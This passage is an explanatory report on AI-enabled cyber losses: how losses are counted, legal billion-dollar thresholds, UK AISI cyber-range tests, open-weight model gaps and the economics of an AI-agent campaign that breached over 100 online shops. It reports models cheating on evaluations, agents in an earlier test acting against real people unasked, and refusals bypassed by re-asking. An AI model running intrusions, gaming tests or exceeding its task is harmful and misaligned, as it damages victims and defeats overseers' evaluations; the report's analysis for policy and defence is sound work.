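# How AI could cause billions of dollars in damage through cyberattacks and accidents

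## What a billion-dollar loss consists of and how it is counted

A cyberattack is an attempt to break into, disrupt or steal from someone else's computer systems. A software accident is an unintended failure of a computer system. Both can cost billions of dollars, and AI can contribute to both. *Who Pays?*, Surnow's analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that find and attack software flaws with minimal human oversight. Companies also let AI systems operate company software, where a mistake can do damage without an attacker. How large the resulting losses are, or could become, depends a good deal on what counts as a loss and what it means to say that AI caused it.

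### The basic terms

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not intend. An *exploit* is code that uses the flaw to gain access or control. The software's maker removes the flaw by issuing an update called a *patch*. A patch protects only those who have installed it, so an old flaw can stay dangerous long after the patch is issued. A vulnerability that attackers start to use before any patch exists is called a *zero-day*, because the maker has had zero days to fix it.

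*Ransomware* is malicious software that locks a victim's data or systems so that the attacker can demand payment. A *worm* spreads from machine to machine without anyone sending it or clicking on it.

An *AI agent* is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and takes many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. *Uplift* is how much more an attacker can achieve with AI than without it. A model that would turn a beginner into a threat may give very little uplift to an expert who could have broken in anyway. Uplift is hard to measure because nobody observes the same attacker working without AI.

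### The parts of a loss

The ransom in a cyberattack makes the news, but it is usually small. Surnow lists ransoms of $4.4 million from Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline operator, in 2021, $15 million from the casino company Caesars in 2023, and $19 million from the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Mange in 2026. Victims also lose output while systems are down, pay for clean-up and legal fees, and suffer damage to their reputations. In an outright theft, the stolen money alone can exceed a billion dollars, as when North Korean hackers took $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025.

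Whether a breach counts as a billion-dollar loss can depend on which costs are included. By Surnow's figures, a data breach at the credit-reporting firm Equifax cost the firm $221.5 million in the short term, $575–700 million in legal settlements and at least $1 billion in court-ordered security improvements, for a total of at least $1.8 billion. But the security improvements were of lasting use to Equifax, and the firm arguably should have paid for some of them earlier. Excluding them reduces the loss to between $0.8 and $0.9 billion.

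All of these are direct losses, which fall on the organisation hit by the attack or failure. Indirect losses fall on others, such as a supplier whose customer stops ordering or a patient whose hospital cannot open its records. Indirect losses are harder to count because the people who bear them may never learn the cause. They can exceed the direct loss when many organisations depend on the one that stopped operating.

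Falls in share prices should be counted separately from other losses. Surnow expects AI-powered attacks to cause stock market shocks, and a large company can lose more market value in a day than it will ever spend on recovery. But much of that fall reflects investors' estimates of the costs already listed, so adding it to those costs would count some losses twice.

### Gross and net loss

Suppose ransomware locks the tills of a bakery that normally sells $20,000 of goods a week. The bakery closes for seven days and pays a technician $3,000 to restore the system, so its gross loss is $23,000.

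Its customers still want bread. They spend $12,000 at rival bakeries that week, and $5,000 of orders for birthday cakes and the like simply wait until the shop reopens. Only $3,000 of sales vanish for good. The bakery itself is down $18,000, because the postponed orders came back to it. The town as a whole is down $6,000: the $3,000 of sales that nobody made, and the $3,000 for the technician, whose hours could have gone to other work. That last figure is the net loss, which leaves out whatever someone recovers, makes up later or gains at the victim's expense. (A careful accountant would also subtract the flour that the bakery did not use.)

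So the loss from the same week can be given as $23,000, $18,000 or $6,000. Reports of large attacks seldom make clear which kind of figure they give, and the gross figure is the easiest to collect. The three figures are closer together when a failure hits all the bakeries at once, since customers then have nowhere else to go. This method works poorly for theft. Strictly, theft causes no net loss, because the thief now has what the victim lost, but estimates of cybercrime count stolen money in full, which is sensible.

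### What cybercrime costs in a year

Published estimates of the yearly cost of all cybercrime run from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, a report for the AI policy research organisation GovAI, went through 27 estimates to find out why. Seven came straight from their sources; the other 20 the three researchers worked out themselves, roughly, from other people's data. In principle the sum is simple. For each type of crime one needs three numbers, and then one adds up the types:

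yearly damage = sum over crime types of (possible victims × share who fall victim × average cost per incident)

Census data and business registers supply the number of possible victims. It is harder to estimate the other two terms and to decide which crimes to count. The estimates below, all from the review, draw on a United Nations study of scam compounds, complaints to the FBI, three economic models by the research institute RAND and a figure from the security company eSentire.

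| Basis of the estimate | Dollars a year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| UN study of scam compounds in South-East Asia | 27–37 billion | Covers one kind of crime |
| FBI complaints, scaled up to the world | 70–630 billion | Stolen money only; rests on a guess at how many victims complain |
| RAND, model 1 | 799 billion | Exposure figures from about 50 Dutch companies; no probability of attack |
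| eSentire | 9.5 trillion | No published method |
| RAND, model 2 | 10.1 trillion | Treats every asset as open to attack; no probability of attack |
| RAND, model 3 | 22.5 trillion | Assumes that typical firms lose what firms in about 900 recorded incidents lost |

The estimate in the FBI row depends heavily on the share of victims who report their losses. Victims reported losses of $16.6 billion to the bureau's complaint centre in 2024. World output is 3.8 times American output, so Lukosiute and colleagues multiplied by 3.8 to estimate global losses. They then multiplied by ten, because a former head of the centre had said that only 10–12% of victims complain, and got $631 billion. If 90% of victims complained, which is hard to believe, the estimate would be $70 billion. The tenfold correction may be too large, since people who lose a lot are probably more likely to report it.

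RAND's estimates reach the trillions because they measure what attackers could destroy or steal if they succeeded everywhere. RAND acknowledged that its second model would count a cornfield as an exposed asset. If its $22.5 trillion figure were actual yearly damage, it would equal about 22% of the world's annual output. Lukosiute and colleagues also suspect that some security vendors' figures run high because large numbers bring publicity.

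They put most trust in victimisation surveys, in which researchers ask a large random sample of people or firms whether they were victims of a crime and how much they lost. The results include victims who never complained to anyone. However, nobody checks the answers, and a bank or an insurer may later reimburse part of the loss a respondent reported.

The estimate for businesses uses a 2025 UK government survey of 2,180 firms. In the preceding year, 43% had experienced a breach or attack, 16% of those had suffered some material harm, and the worst incident had cost the harmed firms £8,260 on average. Averaged over all firms, that is about $726 each. To estimate the worldwide loss, the researchers multiplied this figure by 3 to account for the year's other incidents (their own judgement), by 1.4 million British employers, by 1.8 to include the public sector, and by 32 to scale up to the world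 economy. The result is close to $180 billion, which they round to $200 billion. The UK government warns against extrapolating from its cost data in this way. Fewer than 80 large firms answered the questions about cost, so adding or removing one giant employer could noticeably change the average.

For losses to individuals, the report used a 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults, which put the average yearly loss from six kinds of crime at $49 per person, most of it from bank and card fraud. The report assumed that these crimes make up 30% of cybercrime against individuals and again arrived at about $200 billion. But it inconsistently also gives a share of 14% for 2024, because investment and cryptocurrency fraud have grown so much since the survey. With 14%, the same arithmetic yields about $444 billion.

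The third component is spending on defence. Market researchers estimate that the world spends roughly $200 billion a year on cybersecurity. Lukosiute and colleagues count half of that, because some of it pays for clean-up that the business figure already includes. Their total is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Using the 14% share would bring the total closer to $750 billion, still inside the interval. Their report has not been formally peer reviewed, and they claim only order-of-magnitude accuracy. The estimate seems sound at that level of precision, and it is far more useful than a vendor's estimate in the trillions.

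The GovAI report's estimate leaves out most of what makes single events expensive. The report uses an unusual definition of direct loss, counting only money that ends up with criminals. Indirect loss includes the victim's interrupted business, stolen designs and lost reputation. The estimate excludes indirect loss, apart from some idle staff time in the British survey, so it would count almost none of the loss from a factory that shut down for a month.

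### Three claims about what AI did

Suppose a gang steals $2 million in a year by emailing fake invoices to companies, and writes the emails with a chatbot. Chat logs can prove that the gang used AI, but not how much of the loss AI caused, because the gang might have stolen just as much with emails it wrote itself.

Suppose that without the chatbot the gang would have sent far fewer emails and taken only $500,000. Then AI made the crime larger, and $1.5 million of the $2 million loss is uplift. Suppose instead that nobody in the gang could write the victims' language, and that the gang would not have attempted the crime without the chatbot. Then the whole $2 million depends on AI.

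News reports tend to establish that AI was involved and leave readers to infer how much difference it made. In a typical case, which Lukosiute and colleagues cite from the AI company Anthropic, an intruder used Anthropic's model Claude to search a victim's databases, pull out data and sort it by intelligence value. This is good evidence that AI was involved and fair evidence that it made the intrusion more productive, but it doesn't establish whether the intruder would have managed the sorting by hand.

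National or global totals cannot settle such questions either. If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, AI would need to raise that by only 0.2% to add $1 billion, or by 2% to add $10 billion. The uncertainty range for the base figure spans about $900 billion, so a billion-dollar effect could go undetected in the totals. Lukosiute and colleagues instead propose tracking AI-written code in malware, discussion of AI tools on criminal forums and changes in whom fraud operations hire, with a standing panel of experts to judge the evidence. AI may also reduce the damage on balance, because defenders use it too, according to *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, GovAI's summary of the same work.

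The AI company OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to judge which of its models need special safeguards. The framework covers only "net new" harms, meaning outcomes that could not have been brought about with the tools of 2021 "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". This definition merges two of the claims above about AI's role, because an old type of fraud at a tenth of the old price counts as something that would not have happened without AI.

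### A billion dollars in law

California's SB 53, which became law on September 29, 2025, requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". The enacted text, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model (one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations) will "materially contribute", in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

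The model must also be doing one of three things at the time: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The oversight condition matters a great deal for cyber losses because, on a plain reading, the definition excludes a billion-dollar theft in which a gang steers a model step by step but includes the same theft by an unsupervised agent. The "materially contribute" condition is fairly easy to satisfy. It requires more than the presence of AI, but not proof that the loss would not have happened without it.

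A developer must plan for such risks and, if the harm occurs, report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Reaching the threshold does not by itself bring a fine.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027, in a version that the governor signed on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). The Legislature's amending bill defines catastrophic risk as California does, including the thresholds of 50 people and a billion dollars and the requirement of a single incident. The thresholds for computing power and revenue also match, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days.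 Under both laws, a fall in share value does not count as damage to or loss of property.

It is not entirely clear which losses count toward the $1 billion threshold. Both laws define property as "tangible or intangible property". Stolen cryptocurrency would seem to fit. A month of lost production is more doubtful, since goods that were never made were never property, and neither definition mentions lost sales. An earlier draft of the California bill, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, referred to damage "to rights in money or property" and set the threshold for human harm at 100 people. A court may have to decide whether a stoppage that cost $3 billion in output counts as a $1 billion loss of property.

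OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a far higher bar, reserving the term "severe harm" for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy "hundreds of billions of dollars". The company chose this bar so that the worst risks get the most attention. For legal purposes it has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, which uses the statutory threshold of $1 billion from a single incident. The higher figure may not last. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version of the Preparedness Framework was in progress. The company was still applying the existing version on September 1, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed Astra as the first model to reach the framework's "Critical" level of cyber capability.

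According to Lukosiute and colleagues, xAI sets its threshold for catastrophic damage at $1 billion, and Anthropic has dropped its explicit figure. They use a threshold of $100 billion, which a 20% rise in cybercrime would reach. Read literally, "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, which would take a 40% rise.

Both state laws count only damage from a single incident, and the Preparedness Framework covers only harm that is immediate or cannot be remedied. A worm such as NotPetya in 2017, or a faulty update such as the one behind the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, would presumably count as one incident however many companies it disrupted, though the laws would apply only if a frontier model had contributed. A hundred thousand AI-assisted frauds of $10,000 each also add up to $1 billion, but they meet neither state's threshold. Lukosiute and colleagues think this may be a gap. They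 point to the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act, which includes "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" among the risks developers should assess and does not require that the damage come from a single event.

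## What AI systems can do in tests of cyberattack skill

The stages of a cyberattack are finding a flaw in the target's software, writing an exploit for it, getting into the network, moving from machine to machine, and reaching the goal, such as a customer database or the administrator's account. There is good evidence on how well the best AI models of 2026 find flaws and move through networks, but surprisingly little on how well they get into them.

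Much of the evidence on AI systems' cyberattack skill comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the leading companies' models, often before release. AISI uses two kinds of test. In a narrow task, or capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to exploit a weakness in a single system to read a hidden piece of text. In a cyber range, the model has to link many such steps into one attack across a simulated network.

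### Finding flaws and writing exploits

AISI grades its narrow tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. Apprentice tasks call for one to three years in security, and expert tasks call for ten or more. In 2023 models solved under 9% of the apprentice tasks. By 2025 they solved about half, and one model completed an expert task for the first time, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

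OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out soon afterwards and had about the same ability. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it scored 71.4% on expert tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4. The three-point gap between the top two is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 is better, since the expert tier is small. Before April 2025 no model could do any of these expert tasks, and a year later two models could do about 70% of them.

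AISI put the weaknesses into these tasks, so there is always something to find, which may not be true of real software. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* reports Anthropic's claims that Mythos Preview can find unknown flaws in real code and turn them into working exploits, and that it has already found thousands of serious flaws. Anthropic sells the model, so outside evidence deserves more weight than the company's own claims.

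Some of that evidence comes from Palo Alto Networks, a security company that had early access to Mythos Preview and later tried two other models. It scanned more than 130 of its own products and published advisories on 26 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities), which covered 75 issues. CyberScoop reported that the company publishes fewer than five CVEs in a normal month. Palo Alto Networks was a launch partner in Anthropic's programme, so it is not a neutral source, but a security company has little reason to exaggerate the number of vulnerabilities in its own products.

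AISI also had several models look for weaknesses in its own research platform, a working system with real users. One model found a five-step way for an ordinary user to reach other people's work and data. Finding it cost AISI less than £150 in tokens. (A token is a chunk of text, usually a short word or part of a longer one, and AI companies charge by the token.) AISI's engineers could follow the steps once they saw them, but thought a routine review would probably have missed the problem. This is strong evidence of skill because nobody had planted the weakness and the people who knew the system best had overlooked it.

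ExploitBench is a public benchmark that tests how well AI systems write exploits. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100% on it, up from 78.5% for the model before it, according to the technology writer Alex Goryachev. But Astra scored only 39% on a version of the benchmark rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, which draws on OpenAI's launch announcement.

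The drop may have occurred because historical flaws have been written about at length, so the model could have seen them in training and partly remembered the answers. Or the replacement flaws may be harder. Either way, 39% is the better guide to how Astra would handle a flaw that nobody has described in public. The 100% still matters because many organisations run software with old, well-documented flaws that they have never patched, and attackers can exploit those flaws without devising anything new. Attackers also don't need a high success rate on new flaws, because one working exploit for a widely used product can be used against many targets.

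*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a separate evaluation by the security-testing company Irregular, concludes that the model could consistently find and exploit high-impact flaws across a range of targets. It did not succeed against fully hardened targets, which are systems whose owners have closed off the usual weaknesses.

### Getting in

AISI's first two ranges provide almost no evidence about this stage, because the model starts with access to the network. AISI meant its newest range, Zero Energy, to make the model start outside with no login details and break through the company's outward-facing machines before it could reach anything internal.

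A misconfigured router spoiled this part of the test by letting the models reach internal servers from the beginning. They still had no passwords, but they did not have to get past the network's outer defenses. AISI plans to fix the router and test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

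So these ranges have not yet shown that a model can break into a company from the outside. The exploit results come from a different kind of test, but they suggest that the best models could often do it, since exploiting an exposed machine is a common way in.

### Moving through a network and reaching the goal

AISI built a range called The Last Ones to test models on the later stages of an attack. It simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model has to cross the network and steal data from a protected internal database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones. A model may use up to 100 million tokens per run. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system.

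Both have planted weaknesses and weak security, while Zero Energy has neither. It represents a company that does sensitive commercial research, and to win, a model has to obtain the scrambled password of the research network's chief administrator. The company's office, management and research systems are administered separately, and its security includes encrypted or signed internal traffic and automatic protection on individual machines. AISI spent five months building the range with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design without finding a complete route to the password, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

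The results from Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, are as follows.

| Model | Range | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
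| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

AISI also reports that, on average, Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones and the first version of Mythos Preview completed 22. These averages are useful for tracking progress between models, but an attacker who stopped at step 22 would not get the data.

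With ten runs per model, small differences in scores mean little. Digital Watch reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten runs on The Last Ones, while AISI later counted three. The improvement from three successes to six between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be luck on its own, but the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, where the first version had got stuck in the ordinary office systems before it reached any industrial equipment. The Decoder reported that Anthropic had supplied the newer version to partners.

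AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run on the Zero Energy range. An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in twelve runs are still compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, which would still be alarming. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

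The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The two models were released about ten weeks apart. The five-hour figure in headlines comes from the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

AISI was also struck that the models, given only an objective, formed and tested hypotheses about the defences, and built or repaired their own tools when existing ones failed. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges, where a model can succeed by recognising one familiar weakness after another along a planted route.

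### How the length of task has grown

Three ranges are too few to show a trend, so AISI measures the trend with its narrow tasks. It defines a task's length as the time a human expert would take to complete it. AISI timed people on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It then uses a model's success rates on tasks of different lengths to estimate the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time.

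Suppose a model solves nearly all the ten-minute tasks, 80% of the half-hour tasks and 30% of the four-hour tasks. Its time horizon at 80% reliability is half an hour. The half hour is how long those tasks take a human, and the model may be much faster. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

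AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models over time. If the doubling time is *d* months, then

horizon after *t* months = horizon today × 2<sup>t/d</sup>

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, which would multiply it by 2.8 in a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, which would multiply the horizon by 5.9 in a year. If any single model is left out, the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a research non-profit that measures the same thing for software engineering, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

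Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend as well, by a margin that AISI could not measure properly. The suite has six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and did the same with the sixth after AISI lifted its limit on tokens. Without longer tasks, AISI could not tell whether a model's time horizon was 12 hours or 60.

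At one doubling every 4.7 months, a horizon of 16 minutes would take nearly two years to reach eight hours, but AISI published the Mythos results about eight months after Sonnet 4.5 came out. This comparison somewhat overstates the progress, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model of its time at cyber tasks. AISI says it cannot tell whether the two models are part of a new, faster trend or a one-off.

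The horizons also depend on AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI keeps this limit so that it can compare old models with new ones, but acknowledges that it makes the new ones look weaker than they are. The median successful run on Zero Energy used 73 million tokens. The horizons therefore underestimate what models can do for anyone willing to use more tokens. The doubling time is more reliable, at least up to February 2026.

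### What OpenAI means by "Critical"

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can, without human help, find unpatched flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working exploits for them. The second is that it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

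On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra. By September 1, it had decided that Astra had reached this level. It relied on public and private automated benchmarks and on expert assessments, and found a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol.

The second condition looks easier to meet because it does not require success against many systems or against real ones. Zero Energy comes close to testing it directly. The models received only an objective and worked out their own techniques, and the network had no planted route. GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes therefore support OpenAI's decision, although AISI published them three months after the decision.

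By contrast, Irregular found that Astra did not defeat fully hardened targets. The two results may not conflict, since "hardened" has no agreed meaning. A network can be much better protected than The Last Ones and still be much less protected than a large bank's. On the available evidence, Critical is a fair label under the second condition but a doubtful one under the first. The label describes what the model can do, not what OpenAI lets its customers do with it.

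### From a test score to a loss

The most important difference between the ranges and a large company is that nobody was monitoring the ranges for intruders. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines but no security team or AI system to respond to an intrusion. The median run of 15 hours would give a competent team a long time to notice the intruder and cut it off.

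Models also seem to have improved less at hiding than at breaking in. Irregular scored GPT-6 Astra at 52% for evasion and GPT-5.6 Sol at 51%, even though one solves Zero Energy every time and the other never does. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against taking the Zero Energy result as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Diario TI reports that he also thinks such attacks would be detectable, though detection helps only if the defenders react in time.

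Defenders also affect how much repeated attempts help an attacker. If a model succeeds in 3 runs out of 10 and the runs are independent, an attacker who tries five times has an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>). A 30% success rate is therefore nearly as good as certainty when nobody is monitoring the network, but when someone is, the first failure may alert the victim and the attacker may not get a second try.

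Zero Energy was easier than a real network in some other ways. AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software was missing patches from September 2026 onwards. But the range also lacked two weaknesses that are common in real companies, forgotten old servers and staff who might click on a malicious link. Haigh noted that the range may be more secure than many live networks. He thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could already break into some British organisations on their own.

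The models had their cyber safeguards disabled. An ordinary OpenAI customer would have to get past those safeguards and the company's monitoring to attempt anything similar. The results therefore show what someone could do with a stolen copy of one of the models, a reliable way around the safeguards, or an equally capable model without safeguards.

AISI's independence makes its results more persuasive than a developer's. OpenAI and Anthropic have reasons to present their models as powerful, although a high risk rating also restricts what they can sell. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, before its release, and wants to run the same test on other companies' models. It ran the test without internet access, which was wise because agents in an earlier AISI test had acted against real people and organisations without anyone asking them to.

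Independent tests have problems too. In July AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model reaches the answer by a shortcut that exists only in the test, its score overstates its skill. The wrongly configured router in Zero Energy was a kind of shortcut, though an attacker who found the same mistake in a real company would use it.

Other features of the tests make the scores too low. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that AISI calls its Zero Energy findings "a floor, not a ceiling". A larger budget, better supporting software or a skilled person steering the model could all improve the results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so the ranges provide no estimate of this uplift, which is needed to attribute losses to AI. A team of experts could complete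 The Last Ones without a model, but using one changes the price of an attack and the number they can run at once.

Finally, the tests stop before any money is lost. An administrator's password is very valuable to an extortionist, but using it to cause a billion dollars of damage takes a victim large enough to lose that much, a great many smaller victims, or a product they all depend on. The range results are strong evidence of danger to organisations with modest security and nobody monitoring for attacks, but much weaker evidence about the large, closely monitored companies where a single break-in could cost a billion dollars.

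### How far behind open-weight models are

Safeguards on one AI model give little protection once there is an equally capable *open-weight model*, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Users can remove the open-weight model's safeguards, and its developer cannot monitor those users or take the model back.

In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the gap by comparing an open model's release date with that of the closed model that performs about as well. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks, a gap of 4 months, but matched only Opus 4.5 on the ranges, a gap of nearly 7 months. For most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

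The longer gap on the ranges is arguably more relevant, since an attack is a sequence of steps and GLM-5.2 stalled around step 11 of The Last Ones. AISI gives this gap less weight because it rests on fewer tests. A second Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, did worse on that range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was 7 months older. But a run of 100 million tokens with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost an estimated $1.19 at list prices, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.6.

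These models have weak safeguards against misuse. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits. GLM-5.2 also refused none of the offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks it was given by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

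AISI and CAISI jointly assessed a newer open-weight model, Kimi K3, and found that it also trails the leading closed American models in cyber ability, though their summary doesn't give the lag in months. If the lag of 4 to 7 months held, an open-weight model should have equalled Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, and open-weight models would match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. Haigh also expects them to reach GPT-6 Astra's level during 2027. But AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

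## What attacks cost when AI does the work

A model's score on a cyber range measures whether it can break in, but doesn't tell us whether an attack would make money. Most criminals want money, and breaking into a company has usually taken hours of skilled labour. That labour cost so much that many small companies weren't worth attacking.

### The attacker's sum

An attack pays when

chance of success × takings > cost of the attempt

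Suppose a criminal has a one-in-twenty chance of breaking into a small online shop, and a successful break-in would bring in $2,000. An attempt would then bring in $100 on average. If it takes a hired hacker two days at $300 a day, the attempt would cost $600, so the criminal would lose $500 on average and leave the shop alone. If an AI agent could do the same work for $5, the criminal would gain $95 on average and could go on to the next shop. The attack becomes profitable even though the shop's security is no worse and it has no more money to steal.

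By this reasoning, cheap AI labour should add more attacks on small companies than on large banks, which were already worth attacking at the higher cost of human labour.

AI makes attacks cheaper because an agent replaces hours of paid work, one person can run many agents at once, and agents work through nights and weekends. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, who puts the expense at a "fraction of the cost of human attackers". Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told Forlini that AI tools had become meaningfully better over the past year or so, mainly because AI companies had improved their models' coding.

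AI may do much less to increase what attackers get to keep. Someone who steals card numbers has to find a buyer. Someone who makes a fraudulent bank transfer needs an account to receive it and a person to empty that account before the bank freezes it. Even in the $6.3 billion theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the issuers of some of the stolen coins froze $2.9 billion, according to The Daily Upside's *Cybersecurity Firms Prepare to Fight AI with AI After Black October*.

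Attackers also have to consider the risk of arrest, which AI could raise or lower. An attacker who uses AI instead of hiring people has no accomplices who could inform on him. But if he also uses it to attack more companies, each additional attack is another chance to leave evidence.

### A hundred break-ins for $5,000

One hacking campaign provides real figures for part of this calculation. In early October 2026, Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found about two dozen copies of Cairn that hackers had left open to the internet. Cairn is free software that lets several AI agents divide up a problem and share their results. Through the open copies, Fagerland could watch the hackers' agents at work.

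The busiest of these hackers wrote in Chinese and had started on September 25. By the middle of October the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 websites, mostly online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan, and had succeeded at more than 100. Fagerland estimated that they had used about $5,000 worth of tokens, according to the Reuters report in The Business Times' *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100*. The arithmetic is short:

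$5,000 ÷ 1,200 sites ≈ $4 per site tried

$5,000 ÷ 100 breaches = $50 per breach

The hacker would therefore cover the cost of the AI if the average breach brought in more than $50.

The $5,000 is an estimate, according to TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents*. A Russian account, *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026), cites an average cost of about $5 per task from NorForge's report, including tasks that failed or stopped early. The average success rate across the groups NorForge studied was about 10%, which again implies about $50 per success. The two results agree, but they come from the same researcher and mostly from the same hacker. That hacker ran 1,139 of the 1,269 attack projects that NorForge tracked, according to *Hackers Use AI Agents To Make Over 1,200 Break-In Attempts*.

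The estimate also leaves out servers and the hacker's own time. If he spent 100 hours on the campaign and valued his time at $30 an hour, the cost would rise to only $80 per breach.

He may well have spent less time than that, because his instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. A successful intrusion typically took the agents about 23 hours, so the hundred successes took some 2,300 hours of work. That is more than a full-time employee works in a year, and the agents did it in about three weeks. At $30 an hour, the same hours of human labour would have cost $690 per breach, not counting failed attempts. This comparison is rough, since a good hacker might need far fewer than 23 hours.

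The agents did not need the most capable models to do this. A label in the hacker's setup suggests that he used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a low-cost Chinese model. Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades, was still impressed by the agents. When they found no weakness in one large company's main application, they searched for related systems, found a neglected one and got in after hours of trial and error.

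The price doesn't apply to every kind of target. Any online shop would do for the hacker, so he could ignore the 92% of sites he couldn't break into. Someone who wants to get into a specific bank can't make up for a failure by breaking into a different one.

### What the victims lost

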